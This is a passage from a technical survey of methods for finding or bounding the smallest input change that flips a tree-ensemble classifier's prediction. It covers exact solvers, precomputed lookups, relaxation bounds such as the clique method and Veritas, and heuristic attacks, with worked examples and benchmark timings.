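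In the running example, this method correctly determines whether an evasion exists within each radius, but it doesn't always find the nearest one. Under L-infinity, the nearest evasion that changes only x2 is (4, 12), at distance 6. For a radius of 5, the pruned search finds nothing, and the full search then finds (6, 10) at distance 4. For a radius of 7, the pruned search finds (4, 12) and the method stops, giving a distance of 6 even though r* is 4.

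Cascioli and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets with 33 to 784 features, using L-infinity distance and 10,000 inputs per dataset. They limited the 2016 program to one second per input in the pruned search and one minute in the full search. The table gives total times for six of the boosted models, which had up to 50 trees and a maximum depth of 5 or 6. The last column gives the share of inputs for which the pruned search found no evasion even though one existed.

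| Dataset | Full search | Pruned only | Pruned with fallback | Missed by pruned search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covtype | 7.7 min | 2.6 min | 3.4 min | 7.2% |
| Digits | 20.0 min | 3.2 min | 3.6 min | 2.1% |
| Webspam | 23.7 min | 4.3 min | 5.5 min | 5.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.3 h | 11.3 min | 15.9 min | 6.6% |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 2.7 h | 31.4 min | 44.9 min | 10.1% |
| HIGGS | 3.7 h | 1.3 h | 2.3 h | 1.9% |

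The method with fallback was 1.6 to 5.5 times as fast as the full search across all ten boosted models. For random forests, it ranged from no faster to 7.2 times as fast, and the full search hit a six-hour limit on six of the ten datasets. The random forest with no speedup was for HIGGS, where the pruned search ran out of time on about 70% of the inputs it tried. Over all the experiments, including those with the heuristic Veritas, the pruned search missed 6.4% of evasions on average and at most 11.8%.

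These speedups depend on the radius. On nearly all the boosted models, the share of inputs that needed the full search was almost the same as the share of missed evasions, so about 99% of the inputs had an evasion within the radius and most searches could end quickly by finding one. On a robust model, most inputs have no evasion within the radius, and each of these requires the full search after the pruned one has failed. The method would save little time there and might even take longer.

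The pruned search with fallback can report distances that are far too large. Compared with the full search, it raised the average distance from 0.008 to 0.029 on the boosted digit model and from 0.016 to 0.037 on Covtype. Someone who needs r* could instead use the pruned search's evasion as a warm start for the full program. This would restore the guarantee, but the solver would again have to complete the whole proof.

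### Logic and constraint solvers

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical statements with arithmetic, is an alternative to mixed-integer programming for searching the cells exactly. Tree C becomes three statements, one of which is "if x1 < 6 and x2 < 12, then C = −1". The solver looks for values of x1 and x2 with A + B + C > 0 and a distance below some limit, or proves that there are none. Finding r* takes several such queries with different limits. MACE (Karimi et al., 2020) works this way.

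An SMT formulation is easy to write but usually slower to solve than a mixed-integer program. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares the SMT solver Z3 with the mixed-integer solver Gurobi on a related question, whether a small increase in one feature can flip the prediction and then flip it back. The tests covered 15 models, one feature at a time, with a limit of 5,000 seconds. On ten of the models, Z3 did not finish for any feature, while Gurobi finished for most or all of them. On one of the smaller models both finished, but Gurobi took 0.8 seconds on average and Z3 took 19 minutes. Z3 is probably slower because it has no relaxation that limits the sum of many trees at once, so it has to rule out more combinations one by one.

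MaxSAT uses only true-or-false variables. Hard clauses describe the trees and must hold, while soft clauses carry the penalties for crossing thresholds described earlier.

Raevskaya and Lehtonen introduced this encoding in 2025 for hard-voting forests. These forests choose a class by counting votes, which is simple to express in logical clauses. Soft voting and boosting add up numerical scores, and arithmetic with many digits takes a very large number of clauses.

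Constraint programming gives each feature one variable with a short list of possible values. In CPCF, the method of Khouna and colleagues, this variable is the number of the interval that contains the feature's value, so the variables for x1 and x2 can each be 0, 1 or 2. A small table lists the size of the change needed to reach each interval. Implications connect leaves to intervals, such as "if the input reaches leaf A2, x1 must be in interval 2." The solver deletes values that can no longer be part of a solution, and each deletion may lead to others.

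In the running example, these deletions alone can prove that (9, 6) is optimal. All L1 distances there are whole numbers, so a better evasion costs at most 4:

1. Interval 2 of x1 costs 5 and interval 2 of x2 costs 6, so the solver deletes both.
2. Tree A now always gives −2, so Trees B and C must add up to at least 3.
3. Tree B must therefore give +2, which puts x2 in interval 1 at a cost of 4.
4. Tree C must give at least +1. Its +1 leaf needs interval 2 of x2, so only the +2 leaf is left, and that puts x1 in interval 1 at a cost of 2.
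5. The total is 6, which exceeds 4, so no better evasion exists.

The proof needs no branching or relaxation. In a large ensemble, each tree contributes little to the sum, so the solver can make fewer deductions of this kind and must also branch.

### The 2026 comparison of solvers

According to Vidal and Ferry, better algorithms and hardware have made mixed-integer solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. Using an up-to-date solver is therefore an easy way to save time, although upgrading from a 2020 version will bring only a small part of that gain.

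In May 2026, Khouna and colleagues compared four current methods on ten tabular datasets and three types of ensemble: hard-voting forests, soft-voting forests and XGBoost models. The default models had 100 trees of depth 5. For each dataset and ensemble type, they ran 250 searches under L1, each with eight processor threads and a limit of 900 seconds. The methods were: CPCF, which ran on Google's open-source solver CP-SAT; Parmentier and Vidal's OCEAN, which ran on Gurobi 12; a MaxSAT encoding; and MACE, which uses Z3 and does not support XGBoost models.

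CPCF and OCEAN both found and proved the optimum for more than 99% of the inputs, but CPCF was faster. The table gives median times for soft-voting forests on the six datasets missing from the earlier table on plausibility.

| Dataset | Features after encoding | CPCF | OCEAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 43 | 1.4 s | 5.8 s |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 5 | 2.0 s | 12.0 s |
| Phishing | 30 | 2.1 s | 6.8 s |
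| Credit card | 14 | 3.1 s | 15.7 s |
| German credit | 19 | 3.4 s | 13.9 s |
| Online news | 59 | 6.3 s | 41.9 s |

CPCF was 2 to 12 times as fast as OCEAN on all ten datasets. These times include building the program, which means creating all its variables and constraints in the solver. Without that step, the two took about the same time, so most of CPCF's advantage comes from building its program faster. The advantage largely disappears for someone who builds the program once and tests thousands of inputs with it. Earlier papers usually report only solving time, so their figures look better than the ones in this comparison.

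No approach was the fastest everywhere:

- **MaxSAT** was best on hard-voting forests of moderate size and also did well on datasets with many ordinal features, such as ratings from 1 to 10. With soft voting it was no longer efficient.
- **CPCF** was best overall on soft-voting forests and XGBoost models. As the models grew to 500 trees or a depth of 8, its times rose more slowly than OCEAN's. It also found good evasions earlier in the search, which matters if the solver may run out of time.
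- **OCEAN** was competitive on soft-voting models with a moderate number of thresholds per feature, especially when only solving time counted.
- **MACE** had the best median time in only one of 3,380 comparisons.

Khouna and colleagues summarise these conditions in a small decision diagram that identifies the fastest method in 88% of their benchmark cases. They did not test it on new datasets.

The comparison leaves some gaps for robustness testing. It covers L0, L1 and L2 but not L-infinity, which many robustness studies use and which was the slowest distance in the 2020 timings. It also omits the 2016 program, which works with intervals, as CPCF does, and might do better than OCEAN where OCEAN is weak. The datasets have at most 59 features after encoding, whereas a digit image has 784. To make numerical precision consistent across methods, the researchers gave Gurobi much stricter tolerances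 than in OCEAN's original version, which may have slowed Gurobi down.

### Computing the answers in advance

All the methods so far start a new search for each input. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna and colleagues instead do most of the computation before any input is given. They first merge the cells into boxes with a constant class. Then they store each class's boxes in a KD-tree, a search tree that groups nearby boxes and records the smallest box enclosing each group. The distance from an input to this enclosing box is a lower bound on the input's distance to every box inside.

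In the running example, the input is (4, 6), and the nearest points to it in the three positive boxes are (9, 6), (6, 10) and (4, 12). Suppose the tree groups the first two boxes. The box enclosing them is x1 ≥ 6, which is at L1 distance 2 from the input, while the third box is at distance 6. The search opens the nearer group first and finds that its two boxes are at distances 5 and 6. The third box is farther than 5, so the search stops and returns (9, 6).

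Khouna and colleagues proved that this search is exact for L1, L2 and L-infinity. With more than two classes, running one search for each of the other classes gives r*. Feature weights can change from one input to the next without building a new tree.

The tests of the method used soft-voting forests with 100 trees of depth 5. The preparation times below are per forest, and the columns for 1,000 inputs exclude them.

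| Dataset | Features after encoding | Preparation | 1,000 inputs | OCEAN, 1,000 inputs | Size of search trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 13 | 0.2 s | 1.4 s | 10 min | 0.02 MB |
| FICO (credit) | 23 | 0.9 s | 18 s | 21 min | 5 MB |
| Seeds | 7 | 2 min | 9 s | 84 min | 1.1 GB |
| Diabetes | 8 | 8 min | 32 s | 12 h | 3.2 GB |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 9 min | 45 s | 19 min | 1.8 GB |

The preparation saves time overall only if there are enough inputs. By these figures, the method's total time falls below OCEAN's after about 11 inputs on the diabetes data, 24 on Seeds and 500 on the breast-cancer data. OCEAN took 1.1 seconds per input on the breast-cancer data in this study, compared with a median of 7.2 seconds in the May comparison. Counting OCEAN's preparation separately in this study may partly explain the gap, but the hardware and solver settings also differed.

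The size of the search tree depends more on the number of thresholds than on the number of features. COMPAS and FICO contain only categorical and yes-or-no features, which have one threshold each after encoding, and their search trees are tiny. Diabetes and Seeds have only seven or eight features, but all of them are numerical, and the search trees take up more than a gigabyte. The method could easily be impractical for a model with hundreds of numerical features, and the researchers say that dividing the input space into boxes is the main obstacle to handling larger models.

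Another attempt to convert whole ensembles in advance met the same obstacle. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts the regions in which changing a chosen feature can shift the output by more than a set amount. Converting each ensemble into a single decision diagram, a branching structure that gives the output for every combination of threshold results, solved only 153 of 3,194 test cases within 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. Splitting the problem into parts and estimating the total solved 1,552, but fewer than half of the cases with more than 400 thresholds.

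For larger models, Khouna and colleagues suggest keeping the lookup for most inputs and running an exact solver only for the difficult ones. They also propose replacing the exact division into boxes with a simpler one that encloses it or lies inside it. This would give provable bounds on the distance instead of its exact value.

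## Relaxations that guarantee a safe distance

When an exact search takes too long, a tester can still prove that no evasion exists within some radius. Relaxations do this by dropping some of the constraints a real evasion must satisfy, such as the rule that all the trees receive the same input. The easier problem keeps every real evasion and adds some that no input could produce. If it has no solution within a radius, no evasion exists there, and the radius is a lower bound on r*. If it has one, the check is inconclusive, because that solution may be one of the impossible ones.

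### Why the LP relaxation gives a low bound

The LP relaxation of the 2016 program, which comes with the solver, gives a weak bound on the running example. Under L-infinity its optimum is 1.75, while r* is 4. Even the distance to the nearest threshold, 2, is a better bound.

The relaxed solution crosses three thresholds partially:

| Threshold | Share crossed | Added to that feature's distance |
|---|---|---|
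| x1 = 6 | 7/8 | 7/8 × 2 = 1.75 |
| x2 = 10 | 3/8 | 3/8 × 4 = 1.5 |
| x2 = 12 | 1/8 | 1/8 × 2 = 0.25 |

Tree A still gives −2. Tree B has 3/8 of its weight on the +2 leaf and 5/8 on the −1 leaf, so its output is 1/8. Tree C has 7/8 of its weight on the +2 leaf and 1/8 on the +1 leaf, so its output is 15/8. The sum is zero, which satisfies the flip constraint.

Moving a real input most of the way to a threshold does not change the ensemble's output, but the relaxation counts a proportional share of the effect of crossing it. Under L-infinity, both features can also move by 1.75 at a total distance of 1.75, because only the largest change counts.

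Fixing the radius and maximising the score gives a much better linear program than minimising the distance. For any radius from 2 up to but not including 4, the thresholds x1 = 9, x2 = 10 and x2 = 12 are out of reach, so p2, q1 and q2 are fixed at 1. The constraints force C2 to equal p1, so the output is −1 − 3p1. Its maximum is −1 even when p1 can be fractional, so the relaxation certifies every radius below 4. Under L-infinity, this version always certifies at least as large a radius as the minimising one, because partly crossing thresholds within the radius never requires a distance greater than the radius. Chen and colleagues tested the minimising version, which reached at most 31% of the average r*, so their results probably understate what linear programming can do.

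### Tighter formulations from tree-ensemble optimisation

Researchers in a neighbouring field have studied the same relaxations to find the input with the best predicted outcome, such as the most active drug compound. *Optimization of Tree Ensembles* (2017) uses the same kind of threshold and leaf constraints as the 2016 program. It proves that their relaxation is at least as tight as that of a standard alternative that limits each leaf variable by one split at a time, and reports that the difference can be substantial.

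*Tightness of prescriptive tree-based mixed-integer optimization formulations* (Biggs and Perakis, 2023) shows that even these constraints allow contradictory fractional solutions within a single tree. In the paper's example, a tree splits a feature at 5 and then splits the lower side at 2. Let a be the variable for "below 2" and b the variable for "below 5". The relaxation can set both to one half, which leaves no weight between 2 and 5, and still put half the tree's weight on the leaf for that range. Requiring that leaf's variable to be at most b − a removes the contradiction without excluding any real input.

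Biggs and Perakis propose several tighter formulations. One describes a tree as a union of its leaf boxes and has no fractional corner solutions for a single tree. Another, called expset, switches off more leaves at each split and has no fractional corner solutions for any number of trees that all split on the same single feature. In their simulations, expset generally didn't help the solver reach the optimum sooner, but it gave much tighter relaxations when there were few features. They say the bound from a relaxation is often sufficient for robustness checks.

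None of this helps in the running example, because the 2016 constraints already describe each individual tree exactly. The slack comes from combining three trees with a distance that counts only the largest change. The improvement may also be small for an image classifier with hundreds of features.

### The clique method

Chen and colleagues bound the ensemble's score without linear programming. To check a radius for an input in the negative class, their method removes every leaf whose box lies entirely outside the ball of inputs within that radius. It then adds up the highest remaining leaf value in each tree. No input in the ball can score higher than this sum, so a negative sum proves that the ball contains no evasion.

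| Radius (L-infinity) | Best leaf of Tree A | Tree B | Tree C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| 2 to below 4 | −2 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| 4 | −2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |

In the running example, the method certifies every radius below 4. This is the best possible result because (6, 10) is an evasion at distance 4.

The method searches for the largest radius it can certify by halving an interval ten times. Starting with the interval from 0 to 8, it fails at 4, succeeds at 2, 3 and 3.5, and ends with a certified radius of about 3.992. The remaining gap between 3.992 and 4 is due only to the number of steps. Under L-infinity, testing the distances to the thresholds instead would remove it.

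A tester who needs only one radius can skip the halving but has to choose the radius sensibly. Gerlach and colleagues' results suggest estimating it on an ensemble with far fewer trees but nearly the same depth. This estimate helps the tester choose a radius but doesn't guarantee anything about the full model.

Adding up each tree's maximum gives a loose bound when no single input reaches all the maxima. Suppose two trees split on the same feature at the same threshold, and allowed changes to the input can reach both sides. The first tree gives +2 below the threshold and −3 above it, and the second gives −3 below and +2 above. The maxima add up to +4, but every input gets +2 from one tree and −3 from the other, for a total of −1.

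Merging the two trees fixes this. The method lists all pairs of leaves whose boxes overlap, gives each pair the sum of its two values, and treats the pairs as the leaves of a single larger tree. Only two pairs are possible here, each with a sum of −1, so the bound falls from +4 to −1.

The name comes from a graph in which each leaf is a point and a line joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to each other. Chen and colleagues prove that if every two boxes in a set overlap, then all of them share a region. On each feature, every interval overlaps the one that starts last, so they all contain the values just after its start. Therefore, if a clique has one leaf from each tree, some input can reach all of those leaves.

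Merging all the trees would give the exact maximum, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially. The method instead merges the trees in small groups, say two at a time, then merges the resulting trees in the same way, and stops after a chosen number of levels. It then adds up the largest value from each group. This sum is never below the true maximum, so stopping early is always safe, but the sum can be too high because the largest values in different groups may require contradictory inputs.

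A tester can replace the ball with any other box, such as one that holds some features fixed or allows them only to increase. Chen and colleagues used this to find pixels in digit images that cannot change the prediction on their own, whatever value they take.

### How close the clique bound came to the true distance

The 2019 experiments used boosted trees for nine datasets to compare the bound with exact values from the 2016 program. All features ranged from 0 to 1, and distances were measured in the L-infinity norm. Each percentage below is the average bound divided by the average r*. One column gives bounds for robustly trained models, and the others are for ordinary models.

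| Dataset | LP relaxation | Clique bound | Clique, robust model | Clique time | Exact time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30% | 99% | 100% | 0.001 s | 0.012 s |
| All ten digits | 27% | 100% | 96% | 5.1 s | 6 min |
| ijcnn1 (22 features) | 27% | 87% | 89% | 0.1 s | 4.6 s |
| Diabetes | 31% | 86% | 97% | 0.02 s | 0.06 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 21% | 86% | 78% | 11.8 s | 19 min |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 28% | 81% | 98% | 0.6 s | 23 s |
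| Covtype | 18% | 79% | 70% | 3.4 s | 6 min |
| HIGGS | 12% | 79% | 75% | 1.3 s | 68 min |
| Webspam | 26% | 66% | 73% | 0.4 s | 47 s |

The clique bound was far tighter than the LP relaxation's on every dataset. On HIGGS, computing it took about a second, while the exact program took over an hour. The times for the clique method include all ten steps of the search.

The bound was loosest on Webspam, at 0.0005 against a true average of 0.00076. Chen and colleagues merged the trees of the robust Webspam model only once, in pairs, so more merging might have helped. On a diabetes model with 20 trees, they show that the bound approaches r* as the number of levels increases.

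Some of the percentages are less precise than they look. For the four slowest datasets, the exact average covers only 50 inputs instead of the standard 500, so the two averages may come from different inputs. The 100% for the ten digits was also calculated from figures rounded to 0.011.

A variant of the method uses some of the overlaps between groups. It arranges the groups in a row and looks for the highest-scoring path that takes one leaf from each group, where neighbouring leaves must overlap. For the digits 2 and 6, this raised the bound from 81% to 88% and the running time from 0.6 to 2.4 seconds. On Webspam, it raised the bound by one percentage point and took eight times as long.

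These bounds can also be used to calculate the share of predictions certified at a fixed radius. For a robustly trained model that classifies all ten digits, the clique method certified 78% of the test images at a radius of 0.2. The remaining 22% include misclassified images and images for which the check was inconclusive, so they are not all evasions.

### Veritas, a search that can stop at any time

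The number of levels gives only coarse control over the clique method's running time and memory use. In tests on ten Covtype inputs, merging in pairs took 0.43 seconds on average with two levels and 11 seconds with three, and exceeded the 8 GB memory limit with four. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2021) reports these figures and proposes an alternative, Veritas, which builds leaf combinations one leaf at a time, starting with the most promising.

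Veritas keeps a list of partial combinations, each with compatible leaves from some of the trees. Every partial combination has an optimistic score:

(sum of the chosen leaves) + (for each remaining tree, the highest leaf value still compatible with them).

The search uses the A* algorithm. At each step, it takes the partial combination with the highest optimistic score and extends it with each compatible leaf of another tree. Adding a leaf never raises the optimistic score, so the highest one on the list is always an upper limit on the score of any input in the ball, and the radius is safe once that limit falls below zero.

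For the two contradictory trees, the search starts with an optimistic score of +4. Adding either leaf of one tree leaves a single compatible leaf in the other, so both new optimistic scores are −1. This proves in one step that the two trees can't produce a positive sum.

In the running example with a radius of 4, the search starts with an optimistic score of +2. Only the −2 leaf of Tree A is within reach. In Tree B, choosing the +2 leaf keeps the score at +2, while choosing the −1 leaf lowers it to −1. Veritas continues with the +2 leaf and adds the +2 leaf of Tree C, which completes the combination. No other entry on the list can score higher, so +2 is the exact maximum. The combination's leaf boxes overlap with the ball where x1 is from 6 to 8 and x2 is 10, and any point there is an evasion.

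On a large model, the search may run out of time before it completes a combination in this way. Veritas can find one sooner by giving less weight to the estimate for the remaining trees, which favours combinations that are nearly complete. The score of any complete combination is a lower limit on the maximum. The user can therefore stop at any time and has limits on both sides:

| When the search stops | Result for this radius |
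|---|---|
| Upper limit below zero | No evasion, so the radius is a lower bound on r* |
| A complete combination scores above zero | Evasion found, so the radius is an upper bound on r* |
| Neither | Unknown |

To find a lower bound on r*, the search over radii treats "unknown" as a possible evasion and tries a smaller radius. The final radius may be smaller than r* but never exceeds it.

Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the clique method and the 2016 program on seven of the same datasets under L-infinity. Their boosted ensembles had the same number of trees and the same depths as in 2019, but they tuned the learning rate, which sets how much each new tree contributes. The bounds are again given as shares of the exact average.

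| Dataset | Clique bound | Veritas bound | Clique time | Veritas time | Exact time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ijcnn1 | 90% | 99.5% | 2.8 s | 0.3 s | 9.3 s |
| Covtype | 57% | 99% | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 37 s |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 92% | 95% | 0.07 s | 1.6 s | 0.7 s |
| Webspam | 69% | 95% | 1.2 s | 1.3 s | 36 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 91% | 0.3 s | 6.5 s | 85 s |
| HIGGS | 46% | 88% | 2.9 s | 1.5 s | 44 min |
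| All ten digits | 84% | 86% | 4.3 s | 2.2 s | 30 s |

Veritas gave the tighter bound every time, with the largest gains on Covtype, HIGGS and Webspam. The clique method was much faster on Fashion-MNIST and lost only four percentage points. For the digits 2 and 6, the exact program took less time than Veritas, so a bound was unnecessary. Devos and colleagues could not explain why the solver did so well on that 1,000-tree model.

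The clique method did worse on Covtype and HIGGS than in 2019, when it reached 79% on both. The different learning rates may partly explain this, and they show that a percentage from one model is a poor predictor of the result on another with the same number of trees.

Running times also varied less with Veritas. On Covtype, the clique method averaged 2.9 seconds with a standard deviation of 32, so a few inputs took very long. For Veritas, the standard deviation was 0.07 seconds.

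Stopping the exact solver early also gives lower and upper bounds on the distance, but it would have saved almost no time in these experiments because the two bounds stayed far apart until just before the solver finished. The solver ran for 114 hours in total, and stopping each run once its lower bound reached 80% of its upper bound would have saved 12 minutes. HIGGS accounts for most of those hours, but the saving on the other datasets would also have been only 0.2% to 4%. Veritas needed 2.7 hours for all the inputs, and 82% of its answers were within 20% of the exact distance.

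These timings are from 2021. The exact methods that Khouna and colleagues tested in 2026 reduce the need for a bound when a forest has 100 trees, but their comparison doesn't include Veritas or L-infinity distances.

Bounds can give the exact distance when features are whole numbers. In the first version of the Veritas paper, Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) looked for the smallest change to an image of a digit that would make the model predict a given other digit. Pixel values were whole numbers, so finding an evasion at a radius of 12.4 and proving that none exists at 11.7 would show that the distance is 12. Veritas found the exact distance this way in 99% of 1,260 cases. Its bounds on the score were always tighter than those of the clique method, but they gave a larger certified radius in only 15.5% of cases. In the others, the looser bound was enough to decide each step of the search.

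Both methods do worse on large regions, where more leaves are reachable. The 2020 paper tested this with 2,160 random problems on each of four datasets, and some problems allowed almost the whole input space. Veritas found the exact maximum three to five times as often as the clique method. But in 31% of the HIGGS problems it did not solve, the gap between its upper and lower limits was more than half the upper limit.

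Veritas also accepts rules about which inputs are valid. It can discard a partial combination as soon as no valid input fits it, for example because it requires two mutually exclusive categories. The pruning method of Cascioli and colleagues, described earlier, also works with Veritas.

An older approach, abstract interpretation, comes from program analysis and follows a whole set of inputs through the trees at once. Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, represent these sets as boxes. Their tool can either certify that a digit's prediction is stable or return an input that changes it. Devos and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it checks a fixed radius and doesn't estimate the distance.

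### Lower bounds for L1 and L2

The clique method relies on the L-infinity ball being a box. L1 and L2 balls are not boxes, so two overlapping leaves can each contain points within the radius even though no point within the radius lies in both.

The running example shows this under L1, where r* is 5. At a radius of 4.5, the +2 leaves of Trees B and C both stay, because they start at distances 4 and 2. With −2 from Tree A, the separate maxima add up to +2, so the check is inconclusive. Merging Trees B and C doesn't help by itself, because the two leaf boxes overlap. But the nearest point in the overlap is (6, 10), at distance 6, which is outside the radius.

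Wang and colleagues therefore also compute the distance from the input to the leaves' common box whenever the method combines leaves, and drop the combination if that distance exceeds the radius. In the example, the best remaining combination of Trees B and C contributes +1, so the total is −1 and the radius of 4.5 is safe. With this one merge, the method certifies every L1 radius below 5 and every L2 radius below 4.47, which are the true distances. Without merging, it stops at 4 in both cases.

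Wang and colleagues tested the extension under L1 on five datasets, with robustly trained ensembles of 20 trees. They measured the share of test inputs that were misclassified or not certified at a fixed radius. On four datasets, this share was the same as with the exact program. On the fifth, the digits 2 and 6, it was 8.8% instead of 8.6%, so the bound left about one input in 500 undecided. The method was only two to eight times as fast as the exact program, because the exact program already took less than a tenth of a second on these small models. These results don't show how tight the bound would be with hundreds of deep trees.

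For ensembles of one-split trees, the same paper gives a different bound that handles the shared budget directly. Suppose the input is in the positive class, and let D(b, j) be the lowest score an attacker can reach by spending at most b on the first j features. Then

D(b, j + 1) = the minimum over s from 0 to b of D(b − s, j) + C(s, j + 1),

where C(s, j + 1) is the lowest contribution that feature j + 1 can make if it moves by at most s. Filling in a table of these values solves the problem, but b and s can be any real numbers, so Wang and colleagues restrict them to a grid. To stay safe, they let every feature move by up to one grid step for free. The computed score can then be too low but never too high. With 20 such trees, the share of uncertified inputs was within 0.1 percentage points of the exact figure on all five datasets, and the method was 40 to 120 times as fast.

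### Lower bounds for several classes

With more than two classes, Chen and colleagues compare the original class with each of the other classes in turn and keep the smallest bound. The same approach works with the exact program. For boosted trees, they combine the trees of the two classes being compared and reverse the signs of one set, which gives a two-class ensemble.

Comparing classes in pairs gives a valid lower bound on r*, because the bound doesn't depend on which class the new prediction is. Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024), in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, report that pairwise comparison gives incorrect results in 7% to 30% of cases on benchmark datasets, but their experiments concern targeted evasion, where the new prediction has to be one particular class.

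For a targeted evasion, the chosen class has to beat all the others on the same input. Devos and colleagues give a forest of three trees in which class 0 beats class 1 only if a person's height is below 200, and beats class 2 only if it is at least 200. An input with a height of 175 has totals of 15, 6 and 18 for classes 0, 1 and 2. An input with a height of 201 has totals of 16, 20 and 8. Class 0 wins one comparison at each height, but the forest never predicts it. Pairwise checks find a solution to each comparison but can't detect that no single input satisfies both.

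Their extension of Veritas handles all the classes in one search, maximising the target class's total minus the highest total among the others. The optimistic score uses the highest possible value for the target and the lowest possible value for each rival in every tree not yet decided. A variant answers the ordinary robustness question in one search instead of one per rival class. It minimises the original class's total minus the highest rival total, and if the minimum is positive, no evasion exists in the ball.

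The tests covered seven datasets with 4 to 26 classes. Excluding one synthetic dataset, pairwise checks were inconclusive for 7% to 30% of the targeted problems with boosted trees and 9% to 27% with random forests. On the letters dataset with boosted trees, the evasion existed in slightly fewer than half of these inconclusive cases, so guessing either way would have been wrong about half the time. The new search took at most about a second on average. It was clearly slower than pairwise checks for boosted trees, where each class has its own set of trees, but often as fast or faster for forests, which use the same trees for every class. Devos and colleagues kept the models small so that no search would time out, with 5 to 20 boosted trees per class and 10 to 40 trees per forest, so these times are weak evidence of the search's speed on larger models.

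Naik and colleagues describe a more recent mixed-integer program that handles several classes. It searches the whole input space for two inputs that differ only in chosen features and receive different predictions. If no such pair exists, changes to those features alone can never flip a prediction. Changes to other features could still flip one, so the result is not a lower bound on r*.

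## Heuristics that find a close evasion quickly

A heuristic attack searches for a close evasion and stops without proving that no closer one exists, so it gives only an upper bound on r*. Attacks often take less than a second on models that take an exact solver minutes. Some read every threshold and leaf value, while others only query the model for its scores or just its predicted class.

### Changing one feature at a time

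Actionable feature tweaking, published in 2017, is one of the simplest heuristics and comes from research on explanations. For each leaf that favours the other class, it moves the input to the nearest point of that leaf's box and checks whether the whole ensemble flips. In the running example, it tests (9, 6), (4, 10), (6, 6) and (4, 12). Only (9, 6) and (4, 12) are evasions, so the method returns (9, 6). This is optimal under L1, but under L-infinity its distance is 5, while (6, 10) is an evasion at distance 4. The method misses (6, 10) because no single leaf requires both changes. Khouna and colleagues group it with other heuristics that look for favourable leaf regions without solving the full problem.

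Kantchelian and colleagues published a fast coordinate descent heuristic for L0 alongside their exact program. It considers every possible single-feature change, makes the one that moves the score furthest towards the other class, and repeats until the class flips.

The difficulty is evaluating all the possible changes. Their boosted digit model had 1,000 trees of depth 4, so it had up to 15,000 thresholds. Testing a value beyond each threshold by running the whole model would take about 60 million comparisons per step. Symbolic prediction gets the same information from one pass through each tree, visiting at most 31,000 nodes in total.

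The pass starts at the root and follows both branches of every split, keeping track of what the path requires of the input. It abandons a branch as soon as reaching it would mean changing two features. At each remaining leaf, it records which feature has to change, the interval it has to enter and how much the tree's output would rise. From (4, 6), the passes through the three trees give:

| Tree | Required change | New leaf value | Gain |
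|---|---|---|---|
| A | x1 to 9 or more | +1 | +3 |
| B | x2 to 10 or more | +2 | +3 |
| C | x1 to 6 or more | +2 | +3 |
| C | x2 to 12 or more | +1 | +2 |

Adding up the gains for each feature gives the score after every single-feature change. Raising x1 to between 6 and 9 gains 3, and raising it to 9 or more gains 6. Raising x2 to between 10 and 12 gains 3, and raising it to 12 or more gains 5. The largest gain lifts the sum from −4 to +2, so the search stops after one step at (9, 6), which is optimal under L0. If the search started from (9, 6) instead, the pass would abandon Tree C's +1 leaf, since reaching it requires both lowering x1 and raising x2.

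According to Kantchelian and colleagues' formulas, the saving over brute force is a factor of roughly the number of trees, although they describe it as exponential. That is still large for an ensemble of 1,000 trees, and it allowed them to generate more than 11 million altered images while training their hardened model.

Coordinate descent can change too many features when some features affect the score only in combination. Suppose the score is −8, one tree adds 10 if features a and b both change, and three other trees each add 3, one for a change to c, one for d and one for e. Changing a or b alone gains nothing, so the method changes c, d and e and reaches +1, although changing only a and b would have reached +2. The published procedure also has no rule for when no single change raises the score, so an implementation needs one. Kantchelian and colleagues do not report how close the method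 comes to the exact L0 distance.

### The leaf-tuple attack

The attack by Zhang and colleagues works in the opposite direction, starting from an evasion and moving it towards the original input. It represents a point by its leaf tuple, the list of leaves that the point reaches, one per tree. As with a cell, the only point that matters in the region where those leaves' boxes overlap is the one nearest to the original input.

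At each step, the attack tries replacing the leaf of one tree while keeping the leaves of all the others. It discards any replacement if the boxes of the resulting leaves have no common region or if the ensemble returns to the original class. Each remaining replacement defines a region of inputs, and the attack moves to the point in these regions closest to the original input. It stops when no such point is closer than the current one.

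Only a few trees need checking at each step. The current point is already the closest in its region to the original input, so any closer point must lie across one of the edges that the current point touches. Each of these edges comes from a split in a particular tree, so only those trees' leaves are worth replacing.

Suppose the attack on the running example starts at (4, 12). The point touches the edge x2 = 12, which belongs to Tree C. Trees A and B keep their leaves, which require x1 below 9 and x2 at least 10. All three leaves of Tree C overlap that area:

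| Leaf of Tree C | Sum | Nearest point | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (current) | +1 | (4, 12) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| +2 | +2 | (6, 10) | 6 | 4.47 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | (4, 10) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Switching to the −1 leaf would restore the negative class, while switching to the +2 leaf keeps the class positive and brings the point closer under L2 and L-infinity. The attack therefore moves to (6, 10), which is the optimum under both distances.

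Under L1, (6, 10) is no closer than (4, 12), so the attack stops at distance 6 even though r* is 5. Moving to (6, 10) anyway would not help, because the L1 optimum, (9, 6), differs from it in the leaves of both Tree A and Tree B. Replacing only Tree B's leaf makes the sum negative, and replacing only Tree A's leaf leads to (9, 10), at distance 9.

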